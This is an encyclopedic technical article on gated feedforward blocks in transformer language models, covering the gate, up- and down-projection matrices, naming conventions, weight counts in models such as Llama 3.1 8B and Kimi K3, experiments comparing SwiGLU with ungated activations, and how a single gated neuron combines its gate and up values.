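# Gated feedforward blocks in transformer language models and what their up-projection weights represent

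## The gated feedforward block and its three weight matrices

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The feedforward block (or MLP) works on each position separately. It maps the position's vector to a wider hidden layer, then back to a vector of the original width.

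In most current models, the feedforward block is gated. Two weight matrices, the gate projection and the up-projection, act on the same input. The block multiplies their results element by element, and a third matrix, the down-projection, returns the product to the original width. The older block had a single input matrix and no such multiplication. Each row of that matrix could be read as a pattern to detect, and the matching column of the output matrix as what the block adds when the pattern is present. A gated block has two input rows for each output column, and it is not obvious what either row means without the other.

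### The residual stream and the two-matrix block

The model maintains a vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each attention or feedforward block computes an output from this vector and adds it back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Its length is the model width, $d$, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

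The block's input is a normalized copy of the stream. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes GPT-2 as applying layer normalization before attention and again before the feedforward block. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that applies RMSNorm to a block's output as well as its input.

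Because of normalization, the output of the input matrices depends on the direction of the residual stream but effectively not on its overall length. The learned RMSNorm scale multiplies each coordinate separately, so one can fold it into the input matrices by multiplying each column by the matching scale, without changing what the model computes. Below, $x$ is the normalized input.

The original transformer of Vaswani and colleagues (2017) used a feedforward block with two matrices and a ReLU between them. ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The original also had bias vectors. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, dropped them, following the code of Google's T5 model, which leaves

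$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x).$$

Here $W_1$ has $m$ rows of length $d$, and $W_2$ has $m$ columns of length $d$. The number $m$ is the hidden size, by convention four times the model width. The same formula is also a sum over the $m$ hidden dimensions:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{1,i}\cdot x)\; w_{2,i}.$$

Each term computes one dot product with the input, sets it to zero if it is negative, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by the result to the output. GPT-2 has the same structure but replaces ReLU with a smoother function, GELU. GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

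### The gated block

The gated block replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$ with a product of two readings of the input:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication, and SiLU is the function $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid. SiLU stays close to ReLU but dips slightly below zero for moderate negative inputs. Both input matrices have $m$ rows of length $d$ and receive the same input. The only structural difference is that the gate projection's result passes through SiLU before the multiplication, while the up-projection's result is multiplied in unchanged.

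Written as a sum, the block becomes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i\; w_{\text{down},i}, \qquad g_i = w_{\text{gate},i}\cdot x,\quad u_i = w_{\text{up},i}\cdot x.$$

In what follows, $g_i$ is the gate value, $u_i$ is the up value, and $a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i$ is the hidden activation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses the same three letters and calls the hidden activations the layer's neurons. A neuron is one hidden dimension of the block and has three weight vectors: a gate row, an up-projection row and a down-projection column. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has 12,288 weights.

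These three vectors form a group because no other weights enter term $i$ of the sum. Work on pruning (shrinking a trained model by deleting weights) relies on this. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) treats all the weights that touch one hidden dimension as a single dependency group. Deleting a neuron's gate row leaves its up-projection row and down-projection column with no effect, so they have to be deleted too.

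Many papers, including Shazeer's, treat $x$ as a row vector and write $xW$ instead of $Wx$. Their matrices are the transposes of the ones above, so a neuron's input weights are in columns and its output weights are in a row.

### Gate functions and where they came from

The gated blocks in use differ in the function they apply to the gate value. The last two columns of the table give each function's output for gate values of −1 and 1.

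| Name | Gate function | At −1 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | sigmoid, $\sigma(z)$ | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Bilinear | none, $z$ | −1 | 1 |
| ReGLU | ReLU, $\max(0,z)$ | 0 | 1 |
| GEGLU | GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$ | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU, $z\,\sigma(z)$ | −0.27 | 0.73 |

The idea is older than the transformer. By Shazeer's account, Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit, or GLU, in 2016 for convolutional language models. Their layer multiplied two linear transformations of the input after passing one of them through a sigmoid. The sigmoid is called a gate because its output lies between 0 and 1, so it can only control how much of the other transformation passes through. Dauphin and colleagues also suggested a version without the sigmoid, which they called a bilinear layer and credited to a 2007 paper by Mnih and Hinton on statistical language models.

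In February 2020, Shazeer, then at Google, adapted the layer to the transformer by replacing the feedforward block's first matrix and activation function with a GLU. Shazeer tried the sigmoid, ReLU, GELU and Swish as the gate function, and also tried using no function at all. Swish is a family of functions, $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, and Shazeer's feedforward blocks fix $\beta$ at 1, which gives SiLU. The paper introduced the names ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU, and the last two did best in its experiments.

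The term "gate" fits these newer functions less well. SiLU and GELU have no upper limit, so the gate side can amplify as well as suppress, and both can turn slightly negative and flip the sign of the product. In the bilinear block, swapping the two input matrices leaves the output unchanged, so there is no basis for calling either one the gate.

GEGLU and SwiGLU use similar gate functions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) writes both in the form $\tfrac{z}{2}[1+\tanh(\cdot)]$, with $z/2$ inside the tanh for SiLU and a cubic in $z$ for the approximation of GELU that Google's Gemma 3 1B uses. Both functions satisfy $f(z) - f(-z) = z$, as the last two rows of the table show. Results about the weights of one variant therefore have a fair chance of applying to the other, though this needs to be tested in each model.

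### What "up-projection" refers to

The term "up-projection" has two common meanings. In a two-matrix block, it is the only input matrix, $W_1$, and its output goes through the activation function. In a gated block, it is the one of two input matrices whose output does not go through the activation function. In this respect, GPT-2's up-projection corresponds to Llama's *gate* projection. A finding about "up-projection weights" in GPT-2 is therefore by itself weak evidence about the matrix of the same name in a gated model.

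Terminology also varies among gated models. Some authors reasonably call both input matrices up-projections, since both map the input to a wider space. Code optimized for speed often stores the two as one fused matrix, which encourages this usage. A few authors use "gate" for the matrix whose output doesn't pass through the activation function. *MosaicBERT* (Portes, Trott and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a GEGLU block in which that matrix, $V$, "gates the output of the GeLU activation function". Multiplication is symmetric, so the description isn't wrong, but it reverses the usual labels.

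The letters used for these matrices are even less consistent than the words. $V$ is the up-projection in Shazeer's notation but the down-projection in *Physics of Language Models* (2025). Code has its own names, and the table includes those used in Hugging Face's Transformers library, Meta's original code for Llama, and TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research.

| Where | Gate projection | Up-projection | Down-projection |
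|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | $W$ | $V$ | $W_2$ |
| Guo and colleagues | $W^{(1)}$, Gate-Proj | $W^{(2)}$, Up-Proj | $W^{(3)}$, Down-Proj |
| *Physics of Language Models* | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $V$ |
| Transformers (Hugging Face) | `gate_proj` | `up_proj` | `down_proj` |
| Llama (Meta) | `w1` | `w3` | `w2` |
| TransformerLens | `W_gate` | `W_in` | `W_out` |

The safe procedure is to find the formula and look for the input matrix that has no function around it. That is the up-projection.

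### Counting the weights

If a designer adds a third matrix and changes nothing else, the block's weight count grows by half. Portes and colleagues accepted this increase. Their gated version of BERT-Base, an older text-encoding model, has 137 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the original. The difference is close to the 28 million weights in one extra 768 × 3,072 matrix for each of the twelve layers.

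Shazeer wanted a fair comparison and so shrank the hidden size instead. Two matrices at hidden size $m$ hold $2dm$ weights and three at hidden size $m'$ hold $3dm'$, so the totals match when $m' = \tfrac{2}{3}m$. Shazeer's models had width 768 and an ungated hidden size of 3,072, which becomes 2,048 with gating:

$$2 \times 768 \times 3{,}072 = 3 \times 768 \times 2{,}048 = 4{,}718{,}592.$$

The number of multiplications per token also stays the same. For model width $d$, the conventional hidden width of $4d$ becomes $8d/3$, so the block has a third fewer neurons. *ParGLU* (Ge, 2026) gives this same width for a gated block on an equal budget.

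The two-thirds rule holds the budget fixed in a comparison, but designers of actual models don't have to follow it. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, so the rule would give it a hidden size of about 10,900. Its actual hidden size is 14,336, or 3.5 times the width. Guo and colleagues note that Gemma 7B's hidden size is eight times its width.

Llama 3.1 8B also shows how much of a model these blocks take up. Each of its 32 layers has three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336, so

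$$3 \times 4{,}096 \times 14{,}336 \times 32 \approx 5.64 \text{ billion weights},$$

spread over 458,752 neurons. That is about 70 percent of the model, and a third of it, 1.88 billion weights, is up-projection. Guo and colleagues put the share above 80 percent for models with grouped-query attention, a design that Llama 3.1 8B also uses and that makes the attention matrices smaller. The two figures agree once one looks at the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B spends about a billion weights on its input and output embeddings, and without those the feedforward share comes to 81 percent.

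### Gated blocks in current models

SwiGLU is the default among models with public weights. *Prox* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted gated variant and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. The 2026 entries in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, include many more models with SwiGLU blocks, such as IBM's Granite 4.1 30B (April), the 3.9-billion-parameter Domyn Edge (October) and Marin's 535-billion-parameter base model (November).

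GEGLU is now used mainly in Google's Gemma family, as *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) notes. The formula for Gemma 3 1B in *Cryptanalytic Extraction* has a gate matrix, an up matrix and an output matrix, with GELU on the gate side. Model descriptions often say only that Gemma uses "GELU". Raschka takes such a label as a sign that a model probably kept the classical two-matrix block, but this inference is wrong for Gemma.

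Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. They replace the single feedforward block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Every expert has its own matrices, so in a gated design the three-matrix structure repeats hundreds of times per layer. Often, one or two shared experts also process every token. Marin's model uses 8 of 384 routed SwiGLU experts per token, plus two shared ones. Some models keep an ordinary block in their first layer or layers, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using experts there too, and choosing them in those layers by a fixed function of the token's identity.

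The Chinese company Moonshot AI took this furthest with Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which activates 16 of 896 experts for each token (Kimi, 2026). According to *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a shared matrix first compresses the input from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and each routed expert is a gated block of width 3,584 and hidden size 3,072. One expert therefore holds 33 million weights, and one layer's routed experts hold 29.6 billion. Raschka lists 92 expert layers, so the routed experts hold about 2.7 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. A single layer has more than 2.7 million neurons, and each token uses about 2 percent of them.

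Kimi K3 strains the definitions above in two ways. Its routed experts never see the residual stream itself, only the compressed version, so an up-projection row there is a direction in the compressed space. To compare it with anything in the stream, one first has to carry it back through the compressing matrix. (Li and colleagues use "up projection" for yet another matrix, the one that expands the experts' combined output to full width again.) The gate function is also new. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 used SwiGLU, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026). K3 computes

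$$a = \big[4\tanh(g/4)\,\sigma(g)\big]\,\big[25\tanh(u/25)\big].$$

For small values this is nearly SwiGLU, since $4\tanh(g/4)$ is close to $g$ and $25\tanh(u/25)$ is close to $u$. For large values, the hidden activation cannot exceed 100 in size. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains the cap as a remedy for activations that grew out of control at this scale. Unlike SwiGLU, K3 shrinks the up value before the multiplication, so an up value of 25 becomes about 19.

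The ungated block is still in use, mainly in NVIDIA's models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 128 routed experts per expert layer, six of them active for each token. Its activation function is squared ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) treats squared ReLU as part of the Nemotron 3 architecture in general. Raschka's entry for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron from March 2026 gives the sequence as an up-projection, squared ReLU and a down-projection. In these models, "up-projection" has its older meaning. Outside NVIDIA, a German-English model from July 2026 reuses the Nemotron 3 Nano architecture without modification.

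Ge's ParGLU, published in November 2026, splits each expert's weights equally between a gated SwiGLU branch and an ungated squared-ReLU branch, then adds the two outputs. Each ungated neuron needs two vectors instead of three, so an expert that would have had 256 gated neurons has 128 gated and 192 ungated ones with the same number of weights.

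## Whether gating improves language models, and proposed reasons

Researchers adopted gated blocks because they did well in experiments, and later proposed several explanations for why they help. At equal size and compute, a gated block usually lowers a language model's loss by about 1 to 3 percent compared with a ReLU or GELU block. Its advantage over the best ungated blocks is smaller, and absent in some comparisons. The best-supported explanation is that the multiplication itself produces most of the gain, while the exact gate function matters less.

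### Shazeer's experiment and a repeat

Shazeer trained eight versions of T5-base, which has an encoder and a decoder of twelve layers each. The versions differed only in their feedforward blocks, and the two-thirds rule for the hidden size kept the number of weights and the compute equal across all eight. Each version trained for 524,288 steps on filling in missing stretches of web text. Shazeer scored them on held-out text by log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct token, so lower scores are better.

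A year later, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison while testing dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* The two setups differ in detail, so results are comparable only within a column.

| Block | Shazeer | Fedus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ungated | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| GELU, ungated | 1.679 | 1.838 |
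| Swish, ungated | 1.683 | 1.847 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | 1.663 | 1.814 |
| Bilinear (no gate function) | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.789 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 1.792 |

Every gated block beat every ungated one in both columns. SwiGLU beat ReLU by 0.041 in the first column and 0.049 in the second, which means 4 to 5 percent lower perplexity. Smoother activation functions can't explain the improvement, because without a gate, GELU and Swish did no better than ReLU.

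Chance is an unlikely explanation too. Shazeer ran each full-length training only once, but also trained each block four times for 65,536 steps to measure the variation between runs. The standard deviations were between 0.003 and 0.010, and SwiGLU led ReLU by 0.053 at that point. The difference between SwiGLU and GEGLU is well within this variation, and its sign differs between the two columns.

The benefit of gating is much less clear in scores on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning (further training on those tasks). On the SuperGLUE benchmark, Shazeer's SwiGLU model averaged 74.56 and the ReLU model 72.76; the standard deviation in earlier T5 work was about 0.4. But on the older GLUE benchmark, the bilinear model scored 83.79, no better than ReLU's 83.80. Fedus and colleagues found a larger SuperGLUE gain for SwiGLU, from 71.66 to 76.00, but ungated GELU got 75.79, so most of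 that gain evidently doesn't need a gate.

Shazeer offered no explanation for any of this and attributed the success of gated blocks to "divine benevolence".

### Comparisons in other codebases

Fedus and colleagues found that most of the changes they tested didn't help, and that many of those that did had been developed in the codebase they used. Shazeer was a coauthor and had worked in the same codebase, so results from other groups are better evidence of whether the gain from gating carries over to other codebases.

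*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares SwiGLU with GELU in models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 112 billion tokens. Averaged over 27 tasks, SwiGLU scored 42.95 and GELU 42.79. With only one model of each kind, that gap is little evidence that either is better. The same team built BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, and kept GELU because SwiGLU initially ran slower. They later traced most of the slowdown to the reduced hidden size, 5,456, which doesn't divide evenly into the units in which a GPU schedules work. They recommended SwiGLU for future models.

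The gain from gating is easier to see in loss, which is a more sensitive measure than task scores. Dey, Soboleva and colleagues (2023), in *BTLM-3B-8K*, switched a 111-million-parameter model from GELU to SwiGLU at matched compute, and its validation loss fell 1.37 percent, from 2.328 to 2.296. Their estimates imply that the change reduced the training compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of about 1.3. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated a factor of 1.17 at 3.6 million parameters.

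Gundlach and colleagues also found that such savings don't simply multiply. When they reverted four modern features of a small transformer together, including SwiGLU, the measured factor was 1.33, although the separate estimates implied a combined factor of 3.55. The gain measured by changing only the feedforward block therefore depends on the rest of the model.

### Ungated blocks that come close

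ReLU and GELU are weak baselines for judging SwiGLU. Squared ReLU, the activation function in NVIDIA's Nemotron models, is a stronger one. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) compares four feedforward blocks in models of 1.3 billion parameters with nearly equal weight counts. It reports an average accuracy over eight tasks of 50.53 percent for SwiGLU, 50.48 for ungated squared ReLU, 50.36 for ReGLU and 48.85 for plain ReLU.

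In the largest comparison of SwiGLU with squared ReLU, Loshchilov and Ginsburg at NVIDIA trained both versions at six sizes, from 1 billion to 30 billion total parameters. The models were mixtures of experts that combined attention with Mamba-2 layers (an alternative to attention) and kept their weight vectors at unit length. SwiGLU had lower loss at every size. Its training loss was lower by 0.42 percent at 1 billion parameters, 0.50 percent at 4 billion and 0.99 percent at 30 billion. The larger models also trained on more tokens, so the growing advantage could come from model size, training length, or both.

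SwiGLU ran up to 5 percent slower in these experiments despite equal weight and operation counts. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that a 1 percent lower loss is equivalent to saving 20 to 25 percent of pretraining time, which leaves a net saving of 15 to 20 percent after the slowdown. They suggest SwiGLU as the default for their architecture.

An ungated block can also outperform a gated one. In *Deriving Activation Functions Using Integration*, Huang and Schlag (2024) introduced xIELU, an activation function with two trainable parameters that let its shape change during training. They tested it in Llama-style models of 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters, with weights and compute matched. xIELU started out behind SwiGLU and squared ReLU but had a lower loss than both after 125 billion tokens. So gating isn't necessary for a good feedforward block, at least at these sizes.

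Gating can hurt performance when the task is to memorize facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and calculated how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2 and Llama designs both stored about 2 bits per parameter. But this version of the test is weak evidence about feedforward blocks, because a GPT-2 without them did just as well.

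When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as Llama-style models, even after the learning rate was tuned. Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the Llama design back toward GPT-2 one feature at a time. In the larger models, replacing the gated block with an ordinary one recovered much of the lost capacity, while switching from SiLU to GELU made no noticeable difference. They explain this by arguing that gated layers are less stable to train and so need more time. The biographies are synthetic, and rare facts are only one part of what a language model learns, so this result doesn't contradict the lower average loss reported for gated models elsewhere, though that average can hide poorer storage of rare facts.

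### The multiplication account

Suppose one direction in the residual stream carries a quantity $p$ and another carries $q$, each indicating how strongly some feature of the text is present. A bilinear neuron whose two input rows read $p$ and $q$ outputs the product $pq$, which is large only if both are large. A ReLU neuron receives a single weighted sum of $p$ and $q$, so a ReLU block has to approximate the product with many linear pieces.

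The argument from this to better language models needs three premises: that gated blocks compute products cheaply, that predicting text requires such products, and that training finds them. The first is easy to prove. Even SwiGLU, which distorts one of the two readings, can produce an exact product with two neurons. By the identity $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)-\mathrm{SiLU}(-z)=z$ from the previous section, a neuron with gate value $p$ and up value $q$, and another with gate value $-p$ and up value $-q$, add up to

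$$\mathrm{SiLU}(p)\,q+\mathrm{SiLU}(-p)(-q)=pq.$$

*Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (Queiruga, 2026) quantifies the advantage for functions of one variable. A ReLU block produces a function made of straight segments, and a ReGLU block produces one made of parabolic segments. Queiruga places the points where neurons switch on at even intervals of $h$, then solves for the remaining weights one segment at a time. Each new ReLU neuron has one free weight, which is enough to match the target function at the end of the segment. The remaining error depends on the target's curvature and is proportional to $h^2$. A ReGLU neuron's up-projection gives it extra freedom to match the curvature too, which leaves an error proportional to $h^3$. Doubling the number of neurons halves $h$, so it divides the error by four without gating and by eight with it.

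In Queiruga's experiments on a smooth test function, the error fell in proportion to the number of neurons raised to the power −2.13 for ReLU and −3.08 for the gated block, close to the theory. The advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows. On a data set of aircraft wing noise with five inputs, the exponents were −0.25 for ReLU and −0.39 for the gated block, and on California house prices with eight inputs, both were −0.09. A feedforward block in a language model has thousands of inputs, and Queiruga acknowledges that the functions it must compute may not be smooth enough to benefit.

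Language-model data give little support for steeper scaling. Gundlach and colleagues fitted loss against compute for small transformers and found exponents of −0.093 for the modern design and −0.089 for a version with four features reverted. They treat this as practically no difference.

The weaker claim, that the product is what helps, has good evidence in Shazeer's table. The bilinear block has no activation function, so it can't switch a neuron off, and multiplication is its only source of nonlinearity. Yet it achieved 71 percent of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU in Shazeer's experiment and 82 percent in the repeat. The original GLU, whose sigmoid makes it the closest to a literal gate, achieved only 34 and 49 percent. Much of the gain therefore comes from the product itself, and the ability to open and close a gate is not the main benefit. (The bilinear block's simple algebra also makes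 its weights easier to analyze, as a later section explains.)

The same account makes sense of squared ReLU. For any number $z$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\cdot z,$$

so a squared-ReLU neuron is a ReGLU neuron whose gate row and up-projection row are the same vector. It is ungated by the usual definition, but it still multiplies. xIELU also has a squared term for positive inputs, since it comes from integrating a function that is linear there. The ungated blocks that rival SwiGLU thus contain the ingredient that plain ReLU lacks.

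Squared ReLU can build a product of two different features indirectly, through the identity $pq=\tfrac14[(p+q)^2-(p-q)^2]$. Each square takes two neurons, so the product takes four neurons and eight weight vectors, compared with two neurons and six vectors for the SwiGLU construction above. This small saving is consistent with SwiGLU's small lead in Loshchilov and Ginsburg's models, but no experiment has shown that it causes the lead.

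The gate and up projections don't need entirely separate weights. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (Tajima, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) uses a single input matrix, with learned binary masks that assign each element to the gate or the up projection. The design is meant to improve speed, because the two input matrices of a gated block require twice as many memory reads as one matrix of the same size. With a SiLU gate, the masked block matched or exceeded SwiGLU's accuracy on downstream tasks. The difference between the two projections seems to be what matters, and they can differ while sharing one set of stored weights.

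### The conditioning account

A gated block could also help by making the model easier to train, regardless of which functions the block can represent. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, using a theory of very wide networks, where each weight moves very little during training and the model's behavior becomes nearly linear in its weights.

1. Training then depends on a matrix $K$, the neural tangent kernel, with one row and one column per training example. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of two gradients, which give the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the network's output on example $i$ and on example $j$. A large entry means that learning from one example strongly changes the output for the other.

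2. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error along each eigenvector of $K$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue limits how high $\eta$ can go, and the smallest determines how long the slowest part of the error takes to disappear. The number of steps therefore grows with the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

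3. Adding a gate multiplies each entry of $K$ by approximately $x_i\cdot x_j/d$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two inputs and $d$ is their length. For random inputs with many dimensions, this factor is close to 1 when $i=j$ and close to 0 otherwise. The examples interfere less with each other, and the eigenvalues move closer together.

Lyu and colleagues prove that replacing ReLU with ReGLU in two-layer networks with Gaussian random inputs lowers the condition number by a factor on the order of $d$. They also measured lower condition numbers after putting gated blocks into GPT-2 and a vision transformer.

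The theory also predicts that the loss curves will cross. The ungated network should learn faster at first because it has a larger top eigenvalue, but the gated one should overtake it once the slow directions dominate. Lyu and colleagues observed this in two-layer networks trained on synthetic data and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Raising the learning rate weakened the effect. They also compared gated and ungated models with equal training loss and found no significant difference in how much worse the models did on new data than on training data. They conclude that the main benefit of gating is faster training.

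This effect plausibly contributes to any benefit from gating, but its size in a real language model is unknown. The theory assumes plain gradient descent, squared error, inputs that are independent random vectors, and weights that barely move. Language models use optimizers that rescale the step for each weight, their weights change a great deal, and their inputs are far from independent random vectors.

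Shazeer's results are compatible with the account but don't single it out. SwiGLU's lead over ReLU was 0.053 after 65,536 steps and 0.041 after 524,288, and a model that merely learns faster would show a shrinking lead of this kind. But loss differences often shrink as curves flatten, whatever their cause. Allen-Zhu and Li's results are harder to fit in, since their gated models learned *less* from limited exposure and trained less stably. The crossing of the loss curves could reconcile the two findings if 100 exposures count as early training, but neither paper tests that. (SwiGLU's role in unstable training comes up again in the section on outliers.)

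### The shape of the gate function

SwiGLU and GEGLU still did somewhat better than the bilinear block, so the gate function does contribute something. One property that SiLU, GELU and ReLU share is an open positive tail: their output keeps growing with the gate value. In August 2026, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether a model needs this. They replaced SiLU with

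$$c_0\tanh(g)\,\mathrm{sech}(g),$$

a function that peaks at $g\approx0.88$ and then falls back to zero. They call the resulting block MemGLU. The constant $c_0$ makes the typical size of the gate's output match that of SiLU at the start of training.

Ge and colleagues trained models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, using three random seeds for each block and size. Each MemGLU model had the same data order and initial weights as its SwiGLU counterpart. MemGLU's loss was 0.11 percent lower than SwiGLU's at the smaller size and 0.12 percent higher at the larger one, and at each size the difference had the same direction for all three seeds. Both differences are less than a tenth of the gain Dey and colleagues measured for SwiGLU over GELU. In the 9-million-parameter model, leaving out the scaling constant affected the loss more than the shape did, lowering it to 0.52 percent below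 SwiGLU's.

These models are tiny, and the change of sign makes it unclear whether MemGLU would fall further behind at larger sizes. Still, the result fits the multiplication account. For small gate values, $\tanh(g)\,\mathrm{sech}(g)$ is close to $g$ on both sides of zero, so MemGLU is nearly a bilinear block there. It differs from a plain product mainly by damping large gate values. Kimi K3 also limits large gate values, but its gate function levels off instead of returning to zero.

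A *trained* SwiGLU model, however, depends heavily on the tail. When Ge and colleagues set the gate's output to zero wherever the gate value exceeded 0.88, without retraining, the loss of the 30-million-parameter models rose by 0.96, from about 3.55. Holding the output at its value at 0.88 instead raised the loss by only 0.12. Only about 5 percent of gate values in those models were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55 percent of the total squared size of the hidden activations. In the MemGLU models of the same size, gate values above 0.88 accounted for 9 percent. Models with almost the same loss can therefore distribute their activity very differently across gate values, and large gate values matter in a trained model partly because of the gate function it was trained with.

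## What one neuron computes from its gate and its up-projection

A neuron in a gated block can write only one vector to the residual stream, its down-projection column. It responds strongly only when its gate value is positive. The up value is a single number whose sign then determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts the column, and the gate and up values together determine how much. The common summary that the gate determines whether a neuron fires and the up-projection determines what it passes on is therefore about half right. When the gate value is negative, the neuron still writes a small amount of the column, with the sign reversed.

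The sign and length of an up-projection row also have no meaning on their own. Multiplying the row by any nonzero number, positive or negative, and dividing the neuron's down-projection column by the same number leaves the neuron's contribution to the block's output unchanged.

### The four sign combinations

Take a neuron whose normalized input has only two coordinates. Its gate row is $(1,0)$ and its up-projection row is $(0,1)$, so the gate value $g$ is the first coordinate and the up value $u$ is the second. For the input $(2,3)$, the hidden activation is

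$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(2)\times 3\approx 1.76\times 3\approx 5.28.$$

Changing the signs of the two coordinates gives four cases.

| Input $(g,u)$ | $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ | Activation $a$ | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,3)$ | 1.76 | 5.28 | adds 5.28 times its down-projection column |
| $(2,-3)$ | 1.76 | −5.28 | subtracts 5.28 times the column |
| $(-1,3)$ | −0.27 | −0.81 | subtracts 0.81 times the column |
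| $(-1,-3)$ | −0.27 | 0.81 | adds 0.81 times the column |

In the first two rows of the table, the gate is open and the neuron's activations are equally large but opposite in sign. A gated neuron can therefore have two strong, opposite effects on the residual stream. A ReLU neuron can't produce both, because its activation is never negative.

In OLMo-7B, an open language model with 32 layers, the output of neuron 30.10972 (neuron 10,972 in layer 30, counting from zero) depends on both its gate and the sign of its up value. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) interprets this neuron by checking which vocabulary tokens its weight vectors match and which texts activate it most. The gate opens if the word "when" is absent from the model's current guess about the next token. The neuron's down-projection column points away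 from "when". If time-related words are present, the up value is negative, so the column is subtracted and "when" is promoted. If time-related words are also absent, the up value is positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further. The gate row therefore supplies a condition and the up-projection row a signed amount, much as the common summary suggests, but the connection to the output word "when" comes from the down-projection column.

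When the gate is open, the sizes of the gate and up values are almost interchangeable. The input $(3,2)$ gives 5.72, close to the 5.28 for $(2,3)$, and for large positive gate values the activation is nearly the plain product $gu$. An up value of zero makes the activation zero, however large the gate value is. So the up-projection has as much influence as the gate on whether an open neuron responds strongly.

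A bilinear neuron multiplies its gate and up-projection values, so $(-2,-3)$ and $(2,3)$ both give an activation of 6. Applying SiLU to the gate value first separates the two cases, giving about 0.72 for $(-2,-3)$ and 5.28 for $(2,3)$.

### What passes through a closed gate

SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, at a gate value of about −1.28, and returns toward zero as the gate value falls further. A closed gate therefore passes at most 28 percent of the up value, with its sign reversed, and only 1.5 percent at a gate value of −6. For GELU the maximum is 17 percent.

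Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations mostly have positive gate values, and that their up values are positive about as often as negative. To explain a neuron's strongest responses, one can usually ignore cases where its gate is closed. But a layer has thousands of neurons, and the small contributions from those with closed gates can add up.

*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) provides evidence that they do. It studies damping, the tendency of a feedforward block to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. Suppose the down-projection column of the two-coordinate neuron is $(0,1)$, the same as its up-projection row. On the input $(2,3)$, the gate is open, and the neuron amplifies the second coordinate by adding 5.28 to it. On $(-1,3)$, the gate is closed, and the same weights damp that coordinate by subtracting 0.81 from it.

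In every gated model tested, closed-gate strengthening neurons accounted for 71 to 140 percent of the damping. The share can exceed 100 percent because open-gate strengthening neurons counteract the damping. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which have ungated blocks, the damping came instead from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. These figures describe the combined effect of many neurons along one direction, so they don't show that any single closed-gate neuron is important. Even so, treating the gate as an on-off switch would miss a substantial part of what the block computes.

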